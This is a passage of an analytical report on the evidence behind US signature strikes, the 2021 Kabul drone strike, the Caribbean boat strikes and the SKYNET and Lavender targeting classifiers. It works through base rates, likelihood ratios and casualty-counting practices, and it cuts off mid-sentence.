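These signatures differ greatly in strength. If men of that age make up a seventh of the population and every militant is one of them, Munter's definition has a likelihood ratio of 7. It would raise a 1% probability that someone is a militant to 6.6%. Armed men in a truck heading for the front are a much stronger sign. Many civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas also carry rifles, so the direction of travel is better evidence than the guns.

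President George W. Bush loosened the rules for strikes in Pakistan in the summer of 2008. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, one of his officials called the result a "reasonable man" standard: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." Barack Obama did not at first realise that some of the drone strikes he authorised were signature strikes. The CIA's deputy director then explained that the agency could see military-age men associated with terrorist activity but didn't necessarily know who they were. In Pakistan, the CIA chose the targets itself, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2011 that the White House usually heard about such strikes afterwards. In 2012 Obama also allowed strikes on unidentified militants in Yemen.

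Officials defended signature strikes by saying that the surveillance behind them could last for days. They could also point to results, since an unnamed former military official quoted in Common Dreams (2013) said that the CIA killed most of the people on its target list without knowing they were there. A better argument is that the law of war lets a soldier fire at someone in an enemy uniform without knowing that person's name. But this argument covers signature strikes only if the target's behaviour is as reliable a sign of membership in an enemy force as a uniform is, and the casualty records make that hard to check.

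### What the casualty records can show

On 17 March 2011, US missiles hit a large jirga, a council of tribal elders, in Datta Khel, in Pakistan's North Waziristan region, and killed about 40 people. The council had met to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. According to a 2012 report by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, the elders had told the local military post about the meeting ten days before. A few Taliban members were there because the dispute couldn't be settled without them. Villagers told the Associated Press that 38 of the dead were civilians or tribal police. Anonymous US officials insisted that the dead were heavily armed men who had acted like militants, some of them with clear links to al-Qaeda.

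Both sides may have described the same scene. A council of this kind brings together dozens of men, some of them armed, and in that region it might well include militants. A signature of "large group of armed men, known militants present" would fit such a gathering. Without the video or the intelligence file, outsiders can't tell what the analysts saw or which signature they applied.

The method of counting the dead can also hide mistakes. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the government in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent (quoted by AOAV, a British charity that studies armed violence). *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (Shoker, 2018) points out that the category covers all men and boys aged sixteen or over, including civilians. In 2016 the government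 denied that it deemed every military-age man near a target a combatant.

If the Times was right, the records would make the strikes look more accurate than they were. Suppose that strikes kill 60 militants, 25 civilian men and 15 women and children. The true share of militants is 60%, but counting the civilian men as militants would raise the recorded share to 85%. It would also keep analysts from learning which signatures had led to mistakes, since nearly every man killed would be recorded as a success.

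Leaked figures from Operation Haymaker, a US special operations campaign in northeastern Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013, show a similar default. According to The Intercept, US aircraft killed 155 people over five months, of whom 19 were intended targets. The military recorded the other 136, nearly nine in ten of the dead, as "enemy killed in action". Some of them may have been fighters, since a wanted commander often travels with others, but the military labeled them enemies because they were at the scene. The figures don't show how many of those labels were correct.

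The same documents give the campaign a success rate of 70%, calculated by dividing the number of intended targets killed by the number of operations. That implies about 27 operations. Both percentages are correct, but the 70% leaves out everyone else who died. Haymaker also targeted particular people, so it can't show how well signature strikes worked, but it does show that many unidentified people can die even when the attackers know their target's name.

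In July 2016, the Obama administration published totals for strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2009 to 2015. It reported that 473 strikes had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. By this count, civilians made up 2% to 5% of the dead. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that tracked the strikes through local reports and witnesses, put civilian deaths at 380 to 801, so its lowest figure was more than three times the government's highest.

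The government argued that it had intelligence outsiders lacked and that militant groups spread false reports. Both claims are plausible, but the government published only totals, so outsiders couldn't compare the two counts strike by strike. The totals also didn't separate signature strikes from other strikes. Common Dreams had already noted that telling them apart was nearly impossible, because a dead leader's name in the news doesn't prove that the attackers knew it before the strike. Donald Trump dropped the requirement for annual public totals in 2019.

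### Near certainty and its successors

Obama tightened the rules in May 2013 with guidance that generally required "near certainty" that a lawful target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The guidance did not define "near certainty" as a percentage. It mostly dealt with identified individuals, but it also allowed strikes on other terrorist targets, such as vehicle bombs, so it did not entirely rule out attacks on unknown people. It did not apply in areas of active hostilities such as Afghanistan. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Obama had also exempted the CIA's Pakistan strikes from a requirement that the target pose an imminent threat to the United States.

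Near certainty failed in January 2015, when the CIA attacked a compound in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan that it believed to be al-Qaeda's, without knowing exactly who was inside. The attack killed Ahmed Farouq, an American al-Qaeda leader, and two hostages, the American aid worker Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto. *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* describes the hostages' deaths as overshadowing a counterterrorism success.

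Obama said the belief that no civilians were present was based on hundreds of hours of surveillance. But a compound where hostages are kept indoors looks the same on video as one with no hostages. Seeing no hostages therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and watching for longer did little to change that. The analysts were apparently right about the compound but wrong that no civilians were inside.

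In 2017, Trump replaced Obama's guidance with looser rules that gave commanders more freedom. The rules kept near certainty as the general standard for avoiding civilian deaths. But the New York Times reported that in some countries the military needed only "reasonable certainty" that it would not kill civilian men, while near certainty still applied to women and children. When Joe Biden took office in January 2021, he required White House approval for such strikes, and in October 2022 he restored near certainty in formal rules. *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones*, which refers to the 2022 rules, describes signature strikes in the past tense. In early 2025, the second Trump administration withdrew Biden's limits and again gave commanders more discretion.

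### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025, US forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed the 11 people aboard, two of them in a follow-up attack about 45 minutes after the first. By 30 November 2026, the military had disclosed 73 such attacks on alleged drug boats, which killed at least 246 people, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels it has designated as terrorist organisations. Many legal experts reject this and call the strikes murder.

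The August 2025 order for the boat strike campaign requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard are members of a designated organisation or affiliated with one. It does not require positive identification of anyone, according to the Washington Post's account of the order, which Isacson and Walsh cite in *Killing Spree*, a report for the advocacy group WOLA. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025) reports that Pentagon briefers described much the same rule to US officials. A CNN story carried by KRDO compares this to the argument that earlier administrations made for signature strikes.

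The word "affiliated" weakens the standard further. Isacson and Walsh report that an official admitted the military considered only one of the 11 people in the first strike a member and the other ten affiliates. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who attended a briefing, said she was told that an affiliate could be up to "three hops away" from a member. If everyone had 50 contacts and none overlapped, about 122,500 people would be within three hops of a single member. Real contacts overlap a great deal, which lowers the number, but three hops could easily cover everyone in a small fishing port.

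The precise targeting criteria are secret. General Francis Donovan, who heads US Southern Command, told Congress in March 2026 that targeting depends on what a boat is seen doing and who the people aboard are affiliated with. The Post had reported earlier that the factors included the boat's route, intercepted communications and the presence of drugs. In June 2026, however, Senator Tim Kaine said there were three criteria and that "evidence of narcotics on the boat" was not one of them. Responsible Statecraft's *Does the Pentagon even know who its boat strikes are killing?* also notes this.

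Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that rigorous intelligence and legal work ties every boat to a designated organisation, but the administration hasn't published the evidence. According to AlterNet, officials privately told lawmakers that boats hit in some strikes had carried cocaine. The Intercept (2025) reported that officials conceded in briefings that they didn't know the victims' identities and couldn't meet the evidentiary burden for holding or trying survivors. US forces handed over all three survivors they are known to have rescued, and none has faced charges.

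The best available figure on accuracy comes from the Coast Guard, which stops suspected drug boats without sinking them. Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, one in five of the vessels it stopped had no contraband aboard, which suggests a precision of about 80% for drugs. This may understate the Coast Guard's accuracy, since crews sometimes throw their cargo overboard. The military's precision may be higher or lower, depending on how carefully it chooses its targets.

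Even if 80% of the targeted boats carried drugs, that would be little evidence that the people aboard belonged to a designated group. Jeremy McDermott of InSight Crime, a research group that studies organised crime, said that the smuggling networks in Sucre, the Venezuelan state that some of the first boats left from, are local gangs and not the designated organisations. If half of the boats carrying drugs worked for a designated group (an invented figure), 40% of all targeted boats would have the alleged link. Some of the people aboard even those boats might be passengers, because boats that carry drugs outward commonly bring travellers back, according to people who know the trade.

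AlterNet also quotes the Post as reporting that, before the first strike, the longer the surveillance aircraft followed the boat, the more confident analysts became that the people aboard were carrying drugs. Longer observation justifies more confidence only if an innocent boat would have looked different. The Kabul strike, which has a much fuller official record, shows what can happen when innocent behavior looks the same as a threat.

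### Eight hours in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. The bomber belonged to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Three days later, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group.

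General Kenneth McKenzie (2021), then head of U.S. Central Command, described the day's events at a press briefing on 17 September. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023), published in the New York Times, added details from 66 partly redacted pages of the command's investigation, which the newspaper had sued to obtain.

| Time | What the drones showed | How the team read it | What Ahmadi was doing |
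|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | A white Corolla stops at a watched house and collects a bag | The car in the warnings, at an ISIS-K base | Picking up his employer's laptop |
| 11:19 | Men unload bags and jugs at another compound | A possible match for a report of an ISIS-K leader dropping off supplies | Visiting his own office |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men load the boot | Explosives | Taking water home |
| 16:11 to 16:39 | Three passengers get out at different places | Part of a suspicious route | Driving colleagues home |
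| 16:51 | The car backs into a walled courtyard and a man approaches | A staging point and an accomplice | Arriving home |

The missile struck at 16:53.

#### The car and the first stop

Intelligence reports said repeatedly that ISIS-K would use a white Corolla in its next attack. They may well have been right, since rockets hit the airport the day after the strike and Times journalists identified the car that had launched them as a white Toyota. But Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan and often turn up in threat reports. If one car in ten in Kabul were a white Corolla, a match to a completely reliable tip would have a likelihood ratio of 10. In a city with 100,000 cars, one of them the attackers', the tip would leave about 10,000 candidates.

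The first stop was therefore the most important clue. Few drivers in Kabul would have a reason to visit an ISIS-K base, so a visit to one could be very strong evidence. The team had as many as six drones watching the house that morning because it was their strongest lead. The Times found that the building was the home of Ahmadi's boss. McKenzie maintained that the location was definitely associated with ISIS-K and that rockets came from there the next day, but the command's investigation put the launch site about 200 metres away. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who led a separate review, did not fault the intelligence itself. In remarks quoted by Janes, a defence publisher, he said the link from the intelligence to "that house, and that car" had probably broken down.

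If it was the wrong house, the visit was almost worthless as evidence, since any employee might visit the boss. The matching car was weak evidence too. If one in ten of Kabul's cars was a white Corolla, and ten ordinary cars had stopped near the house that morning, the chance of seeing at least one white Corolla would have been 65%.

#### The bag, the containers and the route

According to Just Security, the laptop bag matched intelligence about how ISIS-K had carried out the airport bombing, but office workers commonly carry laptop bags. Analysts also judged a package loaded at the car's second stop to be explosives because of its "careful handling and size". People handle computers and food carefully too, and full water containers are heavy. Ahmadi had filled the containers at work because his home had an unreliable water supply, a common problem in Kabul.

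As far as the public accounts show, the report about supplies named neither Ahmadi nor his car, but it looked like independent confirmation because it arrived at roughly the time the men were unloading bags and jugs. In the 36 hours before the strike, the commanders and the strike team received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of which conflicted. With so many reports, a man who spends the day moving people and containers around the city is likely to match at least one.

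Analysts called the car's route "erratic" and consistent with ISIS-K instructions to avoid security cameras, but anyone who drives several colleagues to and from work will take a roundabout route. The car also entered a shopping centre's garage and stopped at a Taliban checkpoint. The Taliban were fighting ISIS-K, so a bomber had good reason to avoid their checkpoints, and this stop should have counted somewhat in Ahmadi's favour.

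#### The courtyard

By late afternoon, ordinary behaviour looked incriminating. One official told investigators that the courtyard seemed a likely staging location, largely because someone shut the gate immediately behind the car and someone else was running inside. People with gates usually close them after a car comes in. The courtyard, about three kilometres from the airport, was the closest the car had come to it all day, but the same was true of any commuter who lived in that neighbourhood.

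One witness told the investigators that new intelligence indicated the airport attack had been delayed until the next day. The team struck anyway because it worried that it might lose the car. A separate CIA drone detected children, possibly inside the car, moments before the missile hit. The released pages mention this drone but not what it detected, and the strike team believed that the area was clear.

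A large fireball followed the impact, and the military took it as evidence of a bomb in the car. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was still citing secondary explosions to defend the strike three days later. Further analysis found that the most likely cause of the fireball was a propane tank behind the car.

### Confirmation bias

Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. The full report is classified, but a public summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS [civilian casualties] in Afghanistan* (2021), found that the people involved sincerely believed the threat was real. Their assessment was "primarily driven by interpretation" of the intelligence and of the car's movements over eight hours. The review attributed the strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication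 breakdowns, and found no violation of the law of war. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) adds that one error was failing to notice a child just before the strike.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret or remember information in a way that supports what one already believes. In the earlier arithmetic, it is a form of double counting. Suppose an analyst who thinks the car belongs to ISIS-K would identify any heavy container in it as a bomb. The analyst is then equally likely to report explosives whether the container holds explosives or water, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The report only repeats the analyst's first suspicion, much as a watchlist entry can repeat an informant's tip.

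The clues also overlapped, which made this worse. Ahmadi's job explained the bag, the containers, the passengers and the winding route, just as a brother in the army could explain most of Christo's file. Suppose the stop at the house left a 5% chance that the car was the attackers', and the team then treated four later clues as independent, each three times as common among attackers as among others. The probability would rise to 81%. But if enough aid workers make similar rounds that the four clues together are only 1.5 times as common among attackers as among others, the correct figure is 7%. These numbers are invented, and nobody in the strike cell is known to have done such a calculation, but they show how eight hours of observation could produce high confidence from very little evidence.

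General McKenzie stressed that this was "not a rushed strike" because the team had followed the car for eight hours. Later in the same briefing, he said there had been no time to establish a pattern of life, the record of someone's routine movements and contacts. That record would have been more useful than several more hours of surveillance that day. If the car had made the same trips all week, with the same passengers and containers, the team could have seen that the errands had nothing to do with an attack on Sunday.

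The review recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a reassessment of how teams check for civilians. CBS News reported that one proposal was a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation. Such a team might have asked how many innocent drivers in Kabul would have looked the same. It would also have needed the intelligence about the delay and the CIA's video, which scepticism alone could not supply. In August 2022 the Pentagon announced a wider plan to prevent civilian deaths, which included measures against confirmation bias and misidentification.

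McKenzie also said that the team had reached "reasonable certainty" that the car was an imminent threat, and that later strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher standard. The Post found the same phrase in the order for the boat strikes, although the rules behind it differ. The Kabul team believed it was acting in self-defence against an attack it expected within hours.

In the Kabul strike, people combined the clues. *'Confirmation Bias' Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* (Mahshie, 2021) describes a strike cell in Qatar that made a series of assumptions over eight hours. The published accounts mention drones, video, intelligence reports and human analysts, but no program that scored the car or labelled its driver, so the strike can't count as an AI error. Software may have helped to collect or sort some of the reports, since McKenzie said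 that most of them came from intercepted signals.

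## SKYNET: the NSA's test of a phone-metadata classifier in Pakistan

For signature strikes, officials decided which behaviour counted as suspicious. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to have software learn this from examples. Its test is unusually well documented because Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked the agency's slides. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a presentation dated 5 June and published by The Intercept (2015), gives the test's design and error rates.

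### Finding couriers by their phones

Al-Qaeda's senior leaders avoided phones and sent many of their messages by courier. The couriers did use phones, and following a courier could lead to a leader in hiding. According to The Intercept, the CIA used calling patterns to track the courier who led it to Osama bin Laden.

The NSA wanted to know whether software could start from "a handful of courier selectors" and find others that behaved like them. A selector is an identifier, such as a phone or SIM number, that an agency searches or tracks. The team scored every selector seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million. It used only metadata, which records who called whom, when, and through which cell tower, but not what they said. Jonas and Harper had recommended call chaining, which works outward from a known suspect's contacts. SKYNET instead searched the whole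 population for strangers with similar habits.

The team calculated 80 features for each selector, covering pattern of life, social network and travel. One feature was the number of different cells a phone had connected to, which was higher for the known couriers because they travelled more. A second presentation, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists other behaviour that interested analysts, including travelling from Peshawar to Lahore and back, only receiving calls, and frequently changing SIM card or handset.

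The team had seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers that the agency attributed to couriers. It trained the classifier on six pairs and checked how highly the seventh scored compared with random Pakistani selectors. It repeated this until each pair had been held out once.

The first method averaged the features of the six training couriers and scored everyone by their closeness to that average. With the threshold set to miss half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged at least 20% of the random selectors. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 11 million of the full 55 million selectors.

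The team then tried a random forest of decision trees. The method builds each tree from a random sample of the records and considers only a few randomly chosen features for each split, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The share of trees that vote "courier" can serve as the score. Trees can also learn combinations of features, such as travelling a lot and rarely calling anyone. Few people do both, though a lorry driver does the first and a grandmother may do the second.

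The forest reduced the false alarm rate to 0.18% "if we're allowed to miss half of [the couriers]", according to the slide. To get more training examples, the team searched intelligence reports in the Anchory database for the word "courier" and an NSA office code, then kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, again with half of the couriers missed.

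### From percentages to people

A false alarm rate of 0.18% on 55 million selectors means about 99,000 false alarms, and 0.008% means 4,400. The number of people would be somewhat lower, since some people use several SIM cards. Precision also depends on how many couriers there are. The slides give no estimate, so this table assumes three different totals and uses the precision formula from the first section:

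| Real couriers | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

At the lower false alarm rate, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 6,250, about thirty times the combined ratio for the four clues in Christo's file. Even so, when only one selector in 550,000 belongs to a courier, a flagged selector probably doesn't belong to one. The bottom row is hard to believe for a group whose leaders were in hiding and limited their contacts, so the precision was probably 10% or less.

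That would still make a very good list of leads. If there were 100 couriers in the country, about one in 89 flagged selectors would belong to a courier, compared with one in hundreds of thousands chosen at random. But if analysts treated every flagged selector as a confirmed courier's, they would be wrong about 99% of the time.

### Seven couriers and eight false alarms

The 0.008% false-alarm rate is based on eight selectors in a random sample of 100,000. Another sample could easily have produced five or twelve. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 15.8 per 100,000, or from 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms among 55 million selectors.

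The miss rate is much less certain. A rate of 50% falls between missing three of the seven couriers and missing four. If the forest caught four, the 95% confidence interval for its overall catch rate is 18% to 90%. With 1,000 real couriers and 4,400 false alarms, its precision would be between 4% and 17%.

Even these wide intervals are valid only if the seven pairs came from unrelated people who were typical of couriers. A courier with two SIM cards could account for two pairs. Two couriers who travelled together would leave nearly identical records, and in the second presentation the NSA tells analysts to look for such "sidekicks". Training on one and testing on the other would make the test too easy. Couriers known from their phones may also be more careless than most, and a courier who leaves his phone at home doesn't appear in the data.

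Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm but that the NSA's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his harshest criticism, which applies only if the NSA tested the model on its training records. The NSA held out each courier in turn, but it also trained the forest on 100,000 random selectors, and the slides don't show whether it measured false alarms on different ones. A random forest can fit its training records almost perfectly, so it would rarely flag a selector that was labelled innocent in training. The usual remedy is to score each record using only the trees built without it. Unless the NSA did this or tested on different selectors, the true false alarm rate could be much higher than 0.008%.

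The team also assumed that none of the random selectors belonged to couriers, which could have made the forest look worse than it was. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a sample of 100,000 selectors would contain about two, and one of the eight false alarms might well have been a real courier. With 10,000 couriers, the sample would contain about 18. A forest that caught half of them would have flagged nine, but this one flagged only eight selectors in total, so the 53% in the table would be too low. For more plausible numbers of couriers, the assumption makes little difference.

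Another measure, the mean reciprocal rank, fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when the team added the new training examples. It is the average of one divided by each held-out courier's position in the ranking. With seven couriers, the drop means little, since one courier slipping from second place to fourth would lower the average by more. But the concluding slide puts the second forest's 0.008% next to the first forest's mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10.

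### Checking against people already under surveillance

The team also ran the random forest on all 55 million selectors. The team couldn't tell which of the top scorers were really couriers, so it counted how many the agency had already "tasked", meaning selected for surveillance. The top 500 included 21 tasked selectors. A random 500 would have included 0.64 on average, which implies that about 70,000 selectors in Pakistan were already tasked. The slide describes the 21 as "leading us to believe that we're on the right track".

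A 33-fold increase over chance shows that the scores were related to what interested the agency's analysts, but those analysts weren't looking only for couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's spy agency, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

The check is also circular. Suppose analysts had been selecting people for surveillance because they often travelled between Peshawar and Lahore and changed SIM cards. A classifier that looked for the same habits would score those people highly, even if the habits had nothing to do with carrying messages. Agreement between the classifier and the analysts would show only that both used the same profile.

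The extra training data had a similar problem. The team kept selectors from the Anchory reports only if their travel looked interesting, then counted it as a success that the forest found other selectors with "courier-like" travel patterns. Some of the 21 tasked selectors may have been training examples, since a number that appears in a report about couriers is likely to be under surveillance. The slides don't show whether the team removed training examples before counting.

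The other 479 selectors could have belonged to undiscovered couriers, innocent travellers or both. The team could have mixed a random sample of them with low-scoring selectors and asked analysts to investigate them all without seeing the scores. If the analysts had found many more couriers among the high scorers, that would have been independent evidence that the classifier could find couriers. The slides describe no such check and mention only "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns".

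The second presentation also counts the same evidence twice, by listing "courier machine learning models" beside travel patterns and SIM swapping as separate signs of suspicious behaviour. A model trained on travel has already used the travel pattern, so its score adds much less than a separate source would. Analysts were also supposed to look for common contacts and shared handsets, then repeat the procedure with the selectors they found, so each round could carry forward mistakes from the one before.

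### Ahmad Zaidan

The team's showcase result was Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera. One slide lists him as the probable owner of the highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, but doesn't give his rank among all 55 million. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and lists Al Jazeera as his employer. Zaidan denied belonging to either group.

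Zaidan had spent his career reporting on the Taliban and al-Qaeda. He interviewed bin Laden more than once, and in 2002 a man handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice. This work requires traveling to places where militants live and calling people close to them. Al Jazeera broadcast the tapes, so Zaidan did literally carry al-Qaeda's messages. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he called journalists "some sort of go-between" for parties that don't talk to each other.

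SKYNET therefore worked as designed when it gave Zaidan a high score. The NSA wanted to find people who use phones as couriers do, and he apparently did. He might have been a useful lead, although tracking a reporter to find his sources raises objections. But a similar pattern doesn't make him a member. SKYNET compared couriers with Pakistanis in general, few of whom travel this way. If it had compared them with reporters who cover militants, the likelihood ratio might have been close to 1. Peter Bergen, CNN's national security analyst, who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, said that "any journalist who spent time with Al Qaeda would be suspect" by that standard.

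The membership label seems to have come from elsewhere. The slide includes Zaidan's number in TIDE, a US database of more than a million names with suspected links to terrorism, so the government apparently already had a file on him. emptywheel, a national security blog, points out that SKYNET had only re-identified someone who was already targeted. This is the circular check applied to one person. His high score looked like a success because he was on the watch list, and it could then be taken as confirmation that he belonged there. The slide gives no other evidence that he was a member.

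Bin Laden's letters, which US forces had taken from his compound in May 2011, a year before the presentation, contained evidence against the label. In one, he told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary but to stay out of the details of how it was run. In another, he worried that somebody might hide a tracking chip in a journalist's belongings before a meeting, and he named Zaidan in particular. This sounds more like a wary source dealing with a reporter than a leader writing about one of his own men. It isn't known whether the SKYNET team had seen the letters.

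Syrian state television had also called Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda, after he reported from a rebel stronghold in early 2012. The US and Syrian governments could both have drawn this conclusion from the same kind of reporting trip, so an analyst who treated the Syrian claim as confirmation could be mistaken.

### The 2016 dispute

In February 2016, Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued in the technology magazine Ars Technica that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, they noted that drone strikes had killed 2,500 to 4,000 people since 2004. The US government had classified most of the dead as extremists, but they may have been innocent. Grothoff and Porup relied on Ball for the technical criticism.

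Their arithmetic is mostly right, since either false alarm rate would produce thousands of wrong flags. The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) called this a case of the base-rate fallacy, the error of ignoring how rare the group being sought is. It added that many people suspected someone at the NSA would notice such a mistake, and that the slides might be only a fragment of the story. The slides support these doubts, because the team counted tasked selectors among the top 100 and top 500, which is consistent with the team knowing that a low false alarm rate alone isn't enough.

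The article had much weaker support for linking wrong flags to deaths. Critics replied that SKYNET was looking for couriers, and that killing a courier means losing a way to find his leaders. They also noted that the slides describe the results as preliminary and that nothing in them connects the scores directly to drone strikes. In the second presentation, the courier models are one input among many, and a "human in the loop" reviews the travel reports. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise told SC Magazine that he expected analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

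The number of people killed is also too low for the flags to have been an automatic kill list. The first forest would have wrongly flagged about 99,000 selectors, but Popular Science puts the total killed by US drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994.

SKYNET could still have contributed to drone strikes indirectly, if a high score led the NSA to watch someone and what it then saw led to a strike. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and The Intercept reported that metadata often helped identify drone targets. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used SKYNET's results.

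### Zaidan v. Trump

Zaidan left Pakistan for Qatar after the slides became public. In March 2017, he and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five air strikes in Syria the previous summer, sued the US government. Their complaint, *Zaidan v. Trump* (2017), alleged that algorithms had led officials to put both men on a list of people to kill. It said SKYNET analysed social media posts as well as travel and communications, although the slides mention only phone records. It also wrongly cited the second presentation, rather than the first, as the one that named Zaidan.

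Zaidan's part of the case, *Zaidan v. Trump*, ended in June 2018, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that he lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because he hadn't shown a plausible injury. The judge accepted for the purposes of the ruling that Zaidan's name was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists. But Zaidan had not plausibly connected that list to a kill list, or alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been the target of a drone strike. He didn't appeal.

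Kareem's claims lasted longer because the five strikes made it more plausible that he was a target. He asked the government to disclose whether it had targeted him, on what basis and by what process. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure could endanger national security, and the district court dismissed the case in September 2019.

In January 2021, the appeals court ended the lawsuit for a different reason, holding in *Kareem v. Haspel* (Henderson, 2021) that Kareem, too, lacked standing. Many forces were bombing the parts of Syria where he worked, and he had not plausibly shown that the United States carried out the strikes or that they were aimed at him. The court did not rule on state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in November 2021 without giving a reason (Farooq and Hooper, *US Supreme Court rejects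 journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit*).

No court in the case examined how accurate SKYNET was. Neither the slides nor the rulings establish whether the NSA used the classifier beyond this test, what threshold it would have chosen, or whether a SKYNET score ever contributed to a strike. They also don't establish what happened to the 479 people in the top 500 whom the agency wasn't already tracking.

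## Lavender: scoring the population of Gaza

Israeli officers have said that their army used a system called Lavender to help choose whom to strike in Gaza. The NSA's slides contain no such link between SKYNET scores and strikes. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to find people to kill. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the early weeks officers approved strikes on them with very little checking.

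The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this and give their own version in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), last updated on 19 October 2026.

| | The officers' account | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant | A database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups |
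| What it produces | A list of suspected militants, most of them junior | Information for analysts; an entry is not enough to make anyone a target |
| Who checks | An officer, for about 20 seconds, to confirm that the target is a man | A trained analyst, whose findings an authorised intelligence officer must approve |
| Who decides | Officers, who had to treat the output almost as an order | An operational commander, after an individual assessment of each strike |

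In a statement of 11 September 2026, the IDF repeated that only humans select and approve strikes. The officers also describe a person approving each target, but they disagree with the army about how much that person checked.

The army's description of Lavender includes no scores or thresholds, but there is good evidence for both. In 2023 "Colonel Yoav", who ran the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a tool that rated Palestinians by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to Abraham, and he stressed that people made the decisions. He didn't name the tool, but Human Rights Watch, which also studied the presentation, believes it was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. An officer also told the Associated Press that Lavender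 ranks suspects. The evidence for 20-second reviews and a 90% accuracy rate is much weaker, because those claims come from Abraham's anonymous sources.

### What goes into a score

Outsiders don't know which features Lavender uses. The best guide is *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that Yossi Sariel published under a pen name while commanding Unit 8200. Sariel describes a "target machine" with hundreds or thousands of features. His examples include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People pick the first features, and the machine later finds more by itself.

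Israel has plenty of data for such a system. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the army's intelligence as about as close to perfect as modern combat allows. But war can change what the data means. Suppose that in peacetime 30% of militants and 5% of other people move house often, a likelihood ratio of 6. Once bombing and evacuation orders have driven nearly everyone from home, the shares might rise to 95% and 90%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.06. A model trained before the war would still treat each move as strong evidence that someone is a militant. One of Abraham's sources made the same point about phones, which Gazans in wartime constantly lose, replace or give to relatives.

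### Learning from known members alone

A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An army has files on known militants but no matching set of confirmed civilians. The Unit 8200 presentation described a method for training a program without one, called positive-unlabeled learning. Known militants are the positive examples, and everyone else is unlabeled, a mixture of civilians and militants the army hasn't found. The program learns which features distinguish the known militants from the unlabeled people, then looks for unlabeled people who resemble the known militants.

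Charles Elkan, co-author of the charity study in the first section, and Keith Noto showed in 2008 how to turn such a resemblance into a probability. If the known members are a random draw from all members, then

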